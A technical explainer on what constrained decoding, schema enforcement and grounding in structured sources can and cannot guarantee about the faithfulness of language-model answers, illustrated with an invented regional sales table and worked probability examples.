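# What constrained decoding and grounding in structured sources can guarantee about faithfulness

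## What faithfulness means and which parts of it a program can enforce

A language model is a program that generates text one token at a time. A token is a short string of characters, such as a word, part of a word, or a punctuation mark. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding procedure then picks one, either the most probable or a random draw, and appends it to the text. These steps repeat until the procedure picks a special end token. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) expresses the model as a function lm : T* → T → [0,1], which takes a sequence of tokens from the vocabulary T and returns a probability for each possible next token. No part of this function represents the facts, so the same process can produce a sentence that gives a company's revenue as 46 million or one that gives it as 64 million.

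Engineers who want answers that rest on a particular source usually begin with retrieval, in which a search component finds passages relevant to the question and places them in the model's input. In the experiments in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026), the model received five passages of about 100 tokens each and had to end every sentence with the number of one passage. Retrieval makes answers drawn from the passages more probable, but it doesn't rule any other answers out. That requires another mechanism, such as constrained decoding or an executor. In constrained decoding, the decoder gives zero probability to tokens that would break a rule before it chooses the next one. An executor is an ordinary program that runs a query, calculation or proof and returns its result.

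Many of these mechanisms need a structured source. A program can address each part of such a source exactly, as it can with a table, a database, a knowledge graph (facts stored as links between entities) or an indexed set of passages. The running example uses the invented sales figures below.

| Revenue, millions | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe without the UK | 40 | 46 |
| UK | 10 | 14 |

In the company's annual report, which is also invented, management states that organic growth in Europe was 9%. Organic growth usually excludes the effect of buying and selling businesses. A user asks the company's question-answering system how much European revenue grew. A program can fetch the UK figure for 2024 by row and column without interpreting anything. If the report has an index of passages, the program can also fetch management's sentence, but the index doesn't record whether that sentence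 answers the question.

### Faithfulness, accuracy and citation

An answer is faithful if it states only what the given source supports, and factually accurate if it matches the world. If a clerk typed 46 into the sales table where the company's ledger has 45, an answer of 46 is faithful to the table but factually inaccurate.

The opposite case appears in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), an early study of news summarisers. A BBC article covered a politician's selection as a candidate for mayor of London without mentioning the election year. One model's summary added "2016", which was correct but came from outside the article. Maynez and colleagues call such additions extrinsic. They call an error intrinsic when the summary misuses content from the source, as when another model described Sadiq Khan, whom the article named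 as the likely main rival, as a former mayor. They were willing to accept accurate additions that improved a summary, but noted that researchers had no consensus on this. The stricter definition is more useful to a builder because the answer can be checked against a definite source.

A system that follows its source closely will also repeat the source's mistakes in fluent prose, and none of the methods for enforcing faithfulness solves that problem. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tested models on turning data records into sentences, with some of the records deliberately false. The false records lowered faithfulness scores by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale according to the model judge that the researchers trusted more, and by 0.18 points according to another.

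Three more terms apply to citations. A citation is valid if it points to a passage that exists in the supplied source. It has support if that passage supports the claim. Reliance means that the model used the passage to produce the claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a faithful citation by three corresponding conditions: the document was among those the model received, it supports the statement, and it had a causal effect on the statement. In the paper's example, a model asked for Germany's capital may write "Berlin" from its training and then cite a document that happens to agree. The citation is valid and has support, but the model did not rely on the document.

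Khan and Bhuyan tested whether a model relied on the sources it cited by planting words from its answer in another source. The model first answered correctly that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited the article on Ledger. They then copied four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman television episode, left the Ledger article in place, and asked again. The answer stayed the same, but the citation moved to the television episode. Citations moved to the planted words for between 9% and 15% of the model's claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a fourth set based on web pages. Wallat and colleagues had found a rate of 57% in a comparable condition, but they used a different model and counted only answers in which the planted words reappeared, so the two rates do not measure quite the same thing.

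Reliance also differs from validity and support in where the evidence for it lies. As *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out, a model can produce identical text whether it drew on the document or on memory. An inspection of the finished answer cannot tell these cases apart. Evidence has to come from experiments that alter the input or from the model's internal computation. (The research literature often calls reliance "citation faithfulness", which invites confusion with faithfulness to a source.)

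### What a guarantee by construction assumes

A guarantee by construction is a property that holds for every output, whatever the model does, provided the surrounding code is correct and the other stated assumptions hold. It differs from a low error rate in tests, which describes only the tested inputs, and from a statistical guarantee, which bounds how often errors occur.

In the work of Nagy and colleagues, such a guarantee comes from a final test of the complete output. In one of their examples, a model must write a sum of odd integers whose total is even. After "1+2", the decoder blocks a plus sign, because the sum would then contain the even number 2. It allows another 2, because "1+221" is still possible. When the model signals that it has finished, the algorithm tests the complete string against the rule and returns it only if it passes. The soundness proof depends only on this final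 test, so if the test is sound, every string the algorithm returns satisfies the rule, even if the guidance during decoding is faulty. The proof does not show that the algorithm will return anything. A guarantee by construction covers only the outputs a system returns, so a system that returns none still satisfies it.

Correct code is thus the first assumption, and it matters who runs that code. According to the *Guarantees* documentation of citeformer, a software library that prevents citations to nonexistent sources, the library itself blocks tokens that would form such a citation when the model runs locally. With some commercial providers, it relies on the provider's validator and has no access to the provider's sampling process. With Anthropic's models, it adds no enforcement and passes on what Anthropic's citation system returns. The user's code receives the same kind of result in each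 case, but whose code has to be correct depends on where the model runs.

The source must also stay intact between when the model reads it and when the check runs. If someone updates a table in between, or software misreads a scanned page, even a valid check can confirm the wrong thing. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) offers cryptographic signatures as an optional protection against tampering. Signatures establish that the data have not changed since the publisher signed them, but not that the data were correct to begin with.

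The last assumption is that nothing reaches the reader unchecked. Solatorio's protocol covers numbers that a model takes from a statistical database. Each record has an identifier, indicator, entity, date, value and unit, and the model must attach the identifier to any number it writes. The renderer, the code that displays the answer, compares each number with its record. It marks matching numbers as verified and shows any other number without the mark or with a warning. The model cannot forge the mark by typing a tick, because the renderer ignores such symbols in the text. If the check came earlier and the model could then rewrite the passage, the mark would guarantee nothing about the final wording. This risk is common because many systems end with verbalisation, in which the model rewords a retrieved or computed result into prose.

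### Seven properties of an answer

A program can check some of the properties people want from a grounded answer more fully than others. The table lists seven, each with a failure from the running example.

| Property | What it demands | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct form | The output parses and fits its schema | A field for a number contains the word "strong" |
| Existing reference | Every row or passage that the answer points to exists | A citation to a table row for Asia |
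| Exact quotation or value | Copied text and figures equal those in the source | 64 million where the table has 46 |
| Correct computation | The result follows from the formula and its inputs | 14 − 10 = 5 |
| Support for the claim | The source supports what the sentence asserts | "German demand lifted sales", with a citation to the table |
| Right reading of the question | The answer addresses what the user asked | The difference between two regions instead of two years |
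| Completeness | The answer leaves out nothing relevant | An answer from the table with no mention of the 9% |

A program can check the first four exactly. To check form, it parses the output and compares it with the schema, a formal description of the fields, types and nesting the output must have. To check references, it looks up each identifier in a list. In citeformer's own test, a model received six sources and a prompt that demanded citations to numbers 7 and 8. The unconstrained model cited them every time, and the constrained one could not.

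A program can check quotations and values exactly only if it is given a rule for comparing them. In Solatorio's demonstration, the World Bank's figure for Philippine growth in 2024 was 5.69201612823412%. The model wrote 5.69%, and the verifier flagged it because it was set to require an exact match. Under a rule that allows rounding to whole numbers, 6% would have passed. The program can apply either rule exactly, but someone has to decide before it runs whether readers should accept 6%.

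Computation needs more care, because a correct calculation can rest on the wrong formula. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed numbers from the annual reports of large American companies and asked models to restore them from the surrounding tables and text. Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model at the time, restored 97% of the figures that it could copy from a single cell and 83% of those that compared one metric across periods or categories, such as year-on-year growth. An executor would remove arithmetic errors from such results, but it would run a wrong formula without an error message. In one of the paper's examples, a fund bought 90% of a venture that then paid 62.1 million dollars for a shopping centre. Two models calculated the fund's payment as 90% of 62.1 million, or 55.9 million, and an executor given that formula would have returned the same answer. The fund had paid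 only 20.2 million, because a mortgage listed in a table covered most of the price.

The remaining three properties generally require a judgement of meaning. Of these, researchers have studied support most closely. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) defines it through logical implication. Let D be the source document, s a sentence of the answer, and E background knowledge of the world. D supports s if it implies s on its own, and contradicts s if it implies the negation of s. The sentence is a fabrication if D implies neither s nor its negation and adding E does not change that. A further class, between support and fabrication, contains sentences that D does not imply on its own but that D and E together do. In one example, the source article states that the golfer Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963, and a summary states that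 he became the youngest winner of the Masters. Whether a reader sees this as a paraphrase or an unsupported claim depends on whether they know golf.

About 9% of the 2,044 sentences that Ding and colleagues examined fell into this middle class, so even a precise definition leaves a builder to decide how much outside knowledge to allow. Automatic judges also don't apply the definition reliably. The best detector in the study, GPT-5 with access to relevant web pages, reached a balanced accuracy of 83.6% (the average of its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful sentences), and that figure excludes the sentences on which knowledge or wording made the verdict uncertain. Newer models may well do better, but any model that judges support will still have a measured error rate, which a string comparison does not. The exception is a claim that is itself a structured record, such as region, year and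 value, because a program can test whether it is supported by checking that it matches a cell in the source.

When a model translates a question in ordinary language into a query, program or formula, checking that it has interpreted the question correctly would require the user's intention as well as the user's words. A program can establish that a query runs and names existing columns. But in the running example, the question doesn't specify whether Europe includes the UK or which kind of growth the user means, and no cell in the table records the answer. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem when they built their test. A sentence such as "revenue increased by ..." can correctly end in a percentage or a sum of money, so they added a hint about the kind of value they expected.

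Researchers disagree about whether completeness is part of faithfulness. *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, excludes it because an answer that omits something or declines to engage may be unhelpful but invents nothing. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, in effect replies that a measure that ignores completeness rewards silence. He asked models to explain strategic decisions in Formula 1 races, where timing data make it possible to list every fact a good explanation should contain. In Portuguese, the model with the highest share of supported claims (0.89) covered only 0.46 of the relevant facts and came last when he weighed both measures. The same model covered 0.84 in English. When he instructed the models to state every supportable fact, average coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47.

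Under the definition used here, an answer can be faithful even if it is incomplete or answers a different question from the one asked. This is a reason to track completeness and the correct reading of the question separately from faithfulness. Abstaining, which means declining to answer or returning an explicit "not found" because the source does not settle the question, is also faithful, since a system that always abstains never states anything unsupported. Santillana could count omissions only because he had fixed which facts mattered for each type of decision: the laps of the pit stops, the change of tyres and the finishing position. A program can count omissions against such a list once something has extracted the claims from the prose, but most questions don't come with one.

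### Why rules about form and source leave errors behind

A schema may require a statement to contain a region, a year and a number, as in "Revenue in Europe without the UK was 46 million in 2025." If 47 replaces 46, the statement still has all three, so any rule that checks only for these accepts both versions. The altered version is an unfaithful twin, meaning the same answer with a different value of the same type in one position.

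A rule about form alone takes only the answer as input, but faithfulness depends on both the answer and the source. If an answer correctly reports a table cell as 46 and the cell is then changed to 47, the answer becomes unfaithful, but the rule's result stays the same because the table is not part of its input. So no rule of this kind can match faithfulness exactly for answers whose content depends on the source. Swapping a value in a faithful answer for another that the rule permits usually makes the answer unfaithful, but there are exceptions. A field that permits only one value has no alternative to swap in, and occasionally the source also supports the new statement.

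Experiments show that output can fit a schema and still contain wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) tested 21 models by giving them a text, a question and a schema. Nearly all outputs fitted the schema, but on text sources even the best model filled only 83.0% of the fields with exactly the right value. In one case the source supported "country music artist" and the output had "American country music artist", which every schema validator accepts. The 83% somewhat overstates the problem, because the scoring also rejects "United States" where the reference answer is "American", and the researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measures the effect of enforcing the schema by testing whether models call the right software function with the right arguments. For two models whose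 calls already had valid form, enforcement changed accuracy by 0.0 percentage points. For a third, it raised the share of calls with valid form by 15.5 points and accuracy by 5.5. Enforcing the schema fixes some answers that were wrong because of their format, but it doesn't correct other errors.

A stronger rule admits only values that occur in the source. In the running example, this excludes 47 and every other figure absent from the table, leaving 46 and three wrong figures: 40, 10 and 14. The number of possible wrong figures falls from unlimited to three. In the terms of Maynez and colleagues, the rule stops extrinsic errors in the values but not intrinsic ones. The remaining errors are silent errors, wrong outputs that pass every mechanical check in the system. They are harder for a reader to catch than an invented number because a reader who searches the source will find them there.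 Their number also grows with the size of the source, and the annual reports in the study by Zhang and colleagues contained 19 tables on average.

When a system describes a table incorrectly, the wrong value is likely to come from elsewhere in the same table. Nan, Flores and colleagues (2022), in *R2D2*, observed that such systems tend to confuse entities of similar types, which a table groups in a column. They used this to create unfaithful sentences for training. For example, they took a correct sentence, based on a list of Assyrian kings, about Sargon, the father and predecessor of Puzur-Ashur II, and replaced Puzur-Ashur II with another king from the same column. They count the result as unfaithful although every name in it appears in the source. When they replaced all the reference answers in a test set with sentences altered in this way, BERTScore, a common measure of textual similarity,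 fell only from 100 to 97.7. A model trained to detect logical implication was more sensitive to the change, but it still accepted 36% of the altered sentences, compared with 86% of the originals.

A sentence can be unfaithful even when every value in it matches the source. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) builds wrong answers by altering a number, replacing an entity or flipping a negation. With a flipped negation, "Revenue did not reach 46 million" can be false even though its only figure comes from the table. Sentences copied word for word can also mislead, as *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) found in summaries assembled from a document's sentences. In an article about Mount Everest, "that" in one sentence referred to the rubbish climbers leave behind. The summary placed the sentence after a different one, so "that" seemed to refer to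 the climbers' low success rate.

A rule built from the source can also be too strict. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a summary that correctly mentioned three fugitives even though the word "three" did not appear in the article. In the running example, the table contains no percentages, so a rule that allows only percentages found in the supplied material would reject any growth rate calculated from the table. The same rule would accept management's 9%.

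Tighter links between answer and source narrow the gap further. Solatorio's protocol ties each number to one record, so a number that matches only some other record fails. But the matching rule compares only the number with the record, not the words around it. A sentence about growth in Malaysia would still receive the protocol's mark if it carried the identifier of the Philippine record and the value 5.7%. To exclude 40 where 46 is right, a rule needs the row and column that the question refers to. If the user picks a region and a year from two menus, the program can use those choices to enforce the match. If the user types a question, the model has to supply the row and column in the translation step, and if it gets them wrong, the program checks the answer against the wrong cell.

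## Constraining the output with a grammar or schema

A program can use a model's answer only if it can parse it, so builders often begin by fixing the answer's form. In the running example, the system might return each figure as a record in JSON, a text format in which programs exchange named values:

`{"region": "UK", "year": 2025, "revenue": 14}`

The schema for this record requires a region ("Europe total", "Non-UK Europe" or "UK"), a year (2024 or 2025) and a revenue, which can be any number. A prompt can describe this format, but the model may still leave out a bracket or add a sentence of explanation. Constrained decoding blocks such outputs if the engine (the software that works out which tokens to allow) supports every rule in the schema.

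### From schema to mask

Before generation starts, the engine compiles the schema into a form it can follow one character at a time. A flat schema like the one above needs only a finite automaton, a set of states with rules for which character leads from one state to the next. Formats that can nest to any depth, such as arithmetic with nested brackets, need a context-free grammar and a parser that remembers which brackets are still open. Compilation can cause a noticeable delay. According to *Structured outputs*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, the first request with a new schema is slower, and the service then keeps the compiled grammar until 24 hours after its last use.

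At each step of generation, the engine works out the current state from the text so far and finds every token that can still lead to a valid output. The decoder masks all other tokens by setting their probabilities to zero. It then renormalises the remaining probabilities, dividing them by their sum so that they add up to 1, and picks a token. Suppose the text so far is `{"region": "UK", "year": 202` and the model gives a probability of 0.5 to the digit 5, 0.3 to 4 and 0.2 to 3. The mask removes 3 because the schema doesn't allow 2023. The other two probabilities sum to 0.8, so 5 now has a probability of 0.625 and 4 has 0.375.

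In general, let x be the prompt, including the source, and y₍<t₎ the tokens generated before step t. Let A(y₍<t₎) be the set of tokens the engine allows next, and p the model's own probability. The masked probability q of a token y₍t₎ is then

q(y₍t₎ | x, y₍<t₎) = p(y₍t₎ | x, y₍<t₎) / Σ p(v | x, y₍<t₎), summed over all v in A(y₍<t₎),

if y₍t₎ is in A(y₍<t₎), and 0 if it is not. The source enters this formula through p but not through A, so the choice among the allowed tokens rests entirely on the model's probabilities.

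*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) proposes measuring how much choice remains by adding up the base-2 logarithm of the number of allowed tokens at each step. Text that the grammar fixes completely, such as a field name, contributes 0 bits. If only the tokens 4 and 5 can complete the year, that step contributes 1 bit. The revenue field contributes much more. The paper also states that if the engine is exact, every completed output belongs to the grammar's language, the set of all strings the grammar accepts. This guarantee does not cover whether generation finishes or whether the content is correct.

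### Tokens that straddle grammar symbols

A grammar describes text in units such as a field name, a colon or a number. The model's tokens have different boundaries because they are based on which character sequences are common in ordinary text. One token may contain a closing quotation mark and the colon after it, while a field name may take three tokens. The engine therefore can't look up which grammar symbol comes next and allow the matching token.

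*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a small language for operations on binary numbers. The model is writing the expression `(bvand s t)` and has produced the opening bracket and the tokens "b" and "v". The parser is still at the bracket because it advances only when an operator name is complete. The lexer, which tracks progress within the name, has already narrowed the options to `bvand`, `bvlshr` and `bvor`. A correct mask must therefore allow a token that starts with "a", "l" or "o" and block one that starts with "x". If a token finishes the operator and continues into the next symbol, the engine has to follow it through both the lexer and the parser.

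If an engine allows a token that no valid output could contain at that point, the output is no longer guaranteed to be valid. If it blocks a legal token, such as one that combines a quotation mark and a colon, the output stays valid, but the model has to write the same text with smaller tokens that it would rarely use. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) explains that a sound mask depends on working out how the model's tokens align with the grammar's, which is difficult to do efficiently. Many engines compute most of this alignment in advance.

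### Masking can favour the wrong valid answer

Even a perfect mask changes the odds among valid outputs, sometimes drastically. Suppose the system has to fill in the region for the figure 46, which the table lists under "Europe without the UK". The right value in the schema is "Non-UK Europe". The model starts with "Europe" with probability 0.9, because it is about to copy the table's label, and with "Non" with probability 0.1. After "Europe", the only valid ending is " total", which has probability 0.01. After "Non", it is "-UK Europe", which has probability 0.9. Without the mask, the model is ten times as likely to produce "Non-UK Europe" as "Europe total", but sampling with the mask produces "Europe total" 90% of the time because it forces the only valid ending.

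Without a mask, the model produces "Europe total" with a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and "Non-UK Europe" with a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. All its other outputs violate the schema. With a mask, both first tokens remain available because each can lead to a valid string, so "Europe" keeps its probability of 0.9. The mask then allows only " total" after "Europe", so "Europe total" also has a probability of 0.9. Conditioning the model on validity instead means rescaling its probabilities for complete valid outputs so that they sum to 1. This gives "Europe total" a probability of 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.09), or about 9%.

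| Output | No mask | Mask | Conditioned on validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Europe total" (wrong) | 0.9% | 90% | 9.1% |
| "Non-UK Europe" (right) | 9% | 10% | 90.9% |
| Violates the schema | 90.1% | 0% | 0% |

The mask turns about nine in ten answers from schema failures, which the program can reject, into wrong answers that pass the check. If the decoder always takes the most probable token, as many extraction systems do, it starts with "Europe" every time and never returns the right region. The model's most probable wording was faithful to the table, and the error arose because that wording did not match the schema.

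The numbers above are invented, but the effect also occurs with real models. In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) prompted Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available model, to produce a string of zeros and ones ending in 1. It did so about 90% of the time. When they imposed a grammar that accepts only 00000 and all five-digit strings of zeros and ones starting with 1, the share ending in 1 fell to 30%, because any output that started with 0 had to continue as 00000.

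*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for when the distortion disappears. A token's future validity is the probability that the model would finish with a valid output if left unconstrained after that token. Masking matches conditioning only if all allowed tokens at a step have the same future validity. In the example, "Europe" has a future validity of 0.01 and "Non" has 0.9.

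They also measured the distortion for Qwen3-8B on sets of 3 to 24 valid JSON strings. Their measure was total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. It ranged from 0.17 to 0.68, compared with 0.81 in the worked example. On strings of balanced brackets, which the model almost never completed correctly by itself, the distance reached 0.996. Speculative decoding, in which a fast method proposes tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them, doesn't reduce this distortion. It preserves the masked distribution, including the distortion, though engineers often describe it as lossless.

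### Grammar-aligned decoding

Park and colleagues use the term "grammar-aligned decoding" for sampling from the conditioned distribution. In principle, a decoder can do this by multiplying each token's probability by its future validity before renormalising. For the first token of the example, this gives 0.9 × 0.01 for "Europe" and 0.1 × 0.9 for "Non", which are the right proportions. Ordinary masking in effect sets the future validity of every allowed token to 1.

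Future validity is hard to compute because it depends on all the continuations the model might write. Nie and colleagues prove that computing it exactly for general context-free grammars is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as a class of counting problems for which no efficient method is known. A simple way to sample from the right distribution without computing future validity is to generate without a mask and discard invalid outputs. This takes about ten attempts per valid answer in the example, but it could take millions with a restrictive grammar and long outputs.

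Park and colleagues propose an algorithm, ASAp, that learns from its own samples. It starts as ordinary masking, with every allowed token's future validity estimated at 1. After each sample, it records how much probability the mask removed and lowers its estimates. If the first sample in the example is "Europe total", the estimate for "Europe" drops from 1 to 0.01, and the probability of getting the same answer next time falls from 90% to 8.3%. After it also draws "Non-UK Europe", the estimate for "Non" drops to 0.9 and the probability of "Europe total" rises to the exact value, 9.1%. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true values as the number of samples grows, provided the model always finishes its outputs eventually.

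This is of little use to a system that generates one answer per question, because the first sample has the same distribution as under masking. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. When Özgü and colleagues ran it with a full grammar for SQL database queries, one sample took about 84 minutes.

Their own method, SHIM, moves the work to a training phase. For each grammar, they generate 1,000 outputs without a mask and record which are valid. A small model then learns to predict validity from the parser's state, the lexer's state and the next token, and the decoder multiplies each allowed token's probability by that prediction. SHIM only reweights tokens that the mask allows, so the guarantee of form still holds. Across 14 grammars for binary-number expressions, it brought the output distribution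 four to five times closer to the target than masking did, at nearly the same speed. The evidence for SQL is thin because they tested only four queries, and plain masking did better on the one that joined two tables.

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) instead retrains the model so that its probabilities fit the grammar. The model generates valid outputs and is rewarded for those to which the original model gives a high probability. In experiments, this reward alone tended to favour generic outputs that dropped information from the input, which shows a limit of the whole approach. *GrammarRL* therefore adds a second reward for outputs from which the original model can reconstruct the input. With both rewards, models of 1 to 8 billion parameters scored an average of 9.8 points higher than with masking across three tasks.

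Grammar-aligned decoding restores the model's own ranking of the valid outputs. When that ranking is right, as in the example, this correction removes most of the silent errors that masking added. But if the figure had been the European total, the same correction would have taken the system from being right 90% of the time to being wrong 91% of the time.

An easier precaution is to log how much probability the mask removes. After "Europe", it removed 99%, which suggests that the model would otherwise have written something the schema does not allow. Renormalisation hides this, because the surviving token ends up with a probability of 1. Tuccio and colleagues score their candidates with the unmasked probabilities for the same reason.

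### When the guarantee of form fails

Commercial services attach exceptions to the guarantee. Anthropic lists three cases in which output may not match the schema. If the model refuses a request for safety reasons, the refusal message takes precedence over the schema. If the output reaches the token limit, it may be incomplete. In both cases the service reports why generation stopped, so the calling program can detect the problem, although a refusal still arrives with the status code for a successful request. The third exception is that the service does not guarantee the capitalisation of values from a fixed list, so it may return "Conversation Topic 3" where the schema has "Conversation topic 3". The service does not signal this mismatch, and a program that compares the strings exactly would treat the value as unknown.

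Anthropic's service rejects schemas with features it does not support, including minimum and maximum values for numbers, limits on string length, and recursive definitions. So the schema in the running example could not require revenue to be at least zero. The company's client libraries for Python and TypeScript can convert a schema with unsupported rules into one the service accepts, and they validate the response when it arrives. The service also rejects requests that combine a schema with its citation feature, because citations have to appear between stretches of text and the schema leaves no room for them there.

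Engines differ widely in how much of the JSON Schema standard they support. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) collected about 10,000 schemas from real applications and evaluated six tools, including open-source engines and the services of OpenAI and Google. It found gaps in every kind of tool. In *Good-Enough Structured Generation*, a case study presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, popular implementations of constrained decoding covered as few as 50% of 9,558 real schemas. One cause is the mismatch between tokens and grammar symbols, and another is that some schemas compile to an unmanageable number of states. A third is that context-free grammars cannot express some rules, such as a requirement that all items in a list be different when the items can be arbitrary.

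The same study tested a simpler method, in which the model writes its output without a mask and an ordinary validator checks it against the schema. If the output fails, the model receives the error message and tries again. This method reached 95% coverage and typically added one to three seconds per schema. According to the study, models may do unusually well here because they have seen so much JSON in training.

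Validation with retries offers the same guarantee for the outputs it returns, since each one has passed the validator, and it can enforce rules that a mask cannot. However, it adds delay and, for about 5% of schemas, produces no valid output. It may also cause less distortion than masking. In the region example, a first attempt of "Europe without the UK" would fail the check, and the error message could list the permitted values. The model would then choose among complete labels, rather than being restricted by having already generated "Europe" as the first token. The study did not measure this, and a model that must pass a validator may also do so by inventing a value.

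### Valid records with wrong values

The benchmark by Singh and colleagues shows how often output in the correct form can contain wrong content when the sources are harder. The best model filled 83.0% of fields correctly on text. JigsawStack, the company that produced the benchmark, also ranked its own model, Interfaze-Beta, which came sixth of 21 overall. The 5,000 text tests use Wikipedia passages and questions that require combining several facts. Another 209 tests use documents that software had converted from page images to text, and 115 use meeting transcripts. The models received text in every case, so the scores do not measure their ability to read images or understand speech. Human reviewers settled the schemas and reference answers with the help of a language model, and spot checks of the text tests found errors in about 3%.

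| Source | Best exact-value accuracy | Schema compliance of the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 83.0% | 97.2% |
| Image transcripts | 67.2% | 99.5% |
| Meeting transcripts | 23.7% | 86.0% |

Compliance was close to perfect on text, where GPT-5.4 reached 99.97%, but varied more elsewhere. Outputs that violate the schema score zero, which explains some of the missing accuracy on meetings, but not most of it. Qwen3-30B, for example, complied with the schema on 99.1% of the meetings but filled only 19.7% of the fields with the exact value.

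The scoring is also strict for meetings, where many fields hold short descriptions. "First of December" counts as wrong where the reference has "December 1st", and so do correct list items in a different order. A more lenient score based on shared words gave the best model 46% instead of 23.7%. But the models also made plain errors, such as entering "25 to 35" for a meeting that discussed a product for people aged 15 to 35. Newer models have replaced most of those tested and may well score higher, though scores rose little from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4.

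In the main test, the schema appeared only in the prompt. Singh and colleagues also ran three models on the meeting transcripts with the provider enforcing the schema. The change in exact-value accuracy ranged from −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points. Schema compliance rose by about 10 points for two Gemini models but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. Even with enforcement, between 4% and 19% of the outputs violated the schema. The limit of 2,048 tokens per output may account for some of these failures.

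Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026), who have no product in the ranking, reported a similar pattern in *LLMStructBench*. They tested 22 models on 995 synthetic emails, such as requests for sick leave, with five combinations of prompts and format enforcement. The combinations that best secured valid structure, especially for smaller or less reliable models, also increased the number of errors in the content. Part of this increase may arise because wrong values can be counted only in outputs that parse. Even so, in a system that passes records on automatically, a record that used to fail can now enter the database with an error.

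### Required fields and invented values

Sometimes a schema allows no faithful answer. Suppose it requires a number for the UK's organic growth, but management's sentence gives organic growth only for Europe as a whole. The faithful answer is that the source does not state the figure, but the mask allows only tokens that can begin a number. The model might give a probability of 0.97 to `null`, the JSON value for missing data, 0.02 to the digit 9 and 0.01 to other digits. The mask removes `null`, and after renormalisation the digit 9 has a probability of two-thirds. If the decoder picks 9, the record attributes management's 9% to the UK.

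When the schema requires a number and the source supports none, every valid record is unfaithful. Improving the model or the decoding engine can't fix this, and an engine that enforces the schema more reliably will make the system invent a value more often.

In a text field, the model can write "not stated" or leave the string empty when the source lacks the information, but a true-or-false field has no equivalent. For example, Anthropic's documentation includes a schema for sales emails with a required true-or-false field for whether the sender requested a demonstration. The example email includes this information, but across other emails, "false" would have to cover both senders who declined a demonstration and senders who didn't mention one.

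The usual remedy is to let the field hold either a number or `null`. The model can then abstain, but it may still write a number, and how often it does so has to be measured. Anthropic also limits each request to 16 fields with alternative types such as "number or null", because they exponentially increase the computation needed to compile the grammar, and to 24 optional fields. For schemas that are too complex, it recommends making fields required where possible, with a default value if there is a reasonable one. That works for a setting such as the preferred language, but a company's growth rate has no reasonable default. Programmers can also make a field required by accident, because Anthropic's Java library marks every field in an automatically generated schema as required, even if the programmer has declared it optional.

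If a schema has too many fields for this, a builder can place a required true-or-false field before the value to record whether the source states it. The program then discards the value whenever the answer is false. The order matters because the model writes the fields in sequence and should record whether the source states a value before it has to produce one.

### Constraints on what a program means

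A grammar can ensure that a formula or program parses, but many programs that parse are nonsense. Semantic constrained decoding extends masking to rules about what a program means. This matters for faithfulness because a model can answer a question by writing a program that an executor then runs. "Semantic" here refers to properties such as whether the types of the values match, so a program can follow the rules and still answer the wrong question.

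The hard part is judging unfinished programs. Adding the number 1 to a piece of text is a type error, but `1 + myString` may still become `1 + myString.length`, which adds two numbers. ChopChop, the system by Nagy and colleagues that kept sums of odd integers even, represents the set of all programs that could follow from the text so far, removes those that break the rules, and checks whether any remain. The set is usually infinite, so ChopChop stores it as a finite structure that refers to itself. No algorithm can decide in every case whether a valid completion exists, and the functions that remove programs may have to approximate.

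The builder has to supply those functions, together with a grammar that specifies how to turn text into the program's structure. Nagy and colleagues wrote them for two tasks: keeping programs in a subset of TypeScript free of type errors, and ensuring that the model's program is equivalent to a reference program under a set of rewriting rules. In both, ChopChop produced acceptable programs more often than masking with a grammar alone did. The equivalence check is suited to rewriting existing code, but it cannot help with a new question, because someone would first need a correct program to serve as the reference.

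*AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) targets properties that depend on the values a program computes. Its example is an unfinished C program that requests memory and stores the result of `16 / num` there without checking that the request succeeded or that `num` is nonzero. Either oversight can make the program misbehave, and no later code can repair it. The builder describes the rules in an attribute grammar, which attaches information such as a variable's type or possible values to each part of the program and defines how that information passes between parts. AGDecode translates the rules and the unfinished program into logical constraints, and an automatic solver determines whether a safe completion exists.

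Solvers sometimes cannot determine whether a check passes. AGDecode can then reject the token, which preserves the guarantee but may block correct programs, or it can continue in case a later check resolves the question. The soundness proof assumes an ideal solver, so the guarantee does not cover a program returned while a check is still unresolved.

| Constraint | What the builder must specify | What can still be wrong |
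|---|---|---|
| JSON schema | Fields, types and permitted values | Any value of the right type |
| Type safety | A grammar and typing rules | A well-typed program for a different question |
| Equivalence | A reference program and rewriting rules | The reference program |
| Safety of C code | An attribute grammar for the unsafe operations | A safe program that computes the wrong result |

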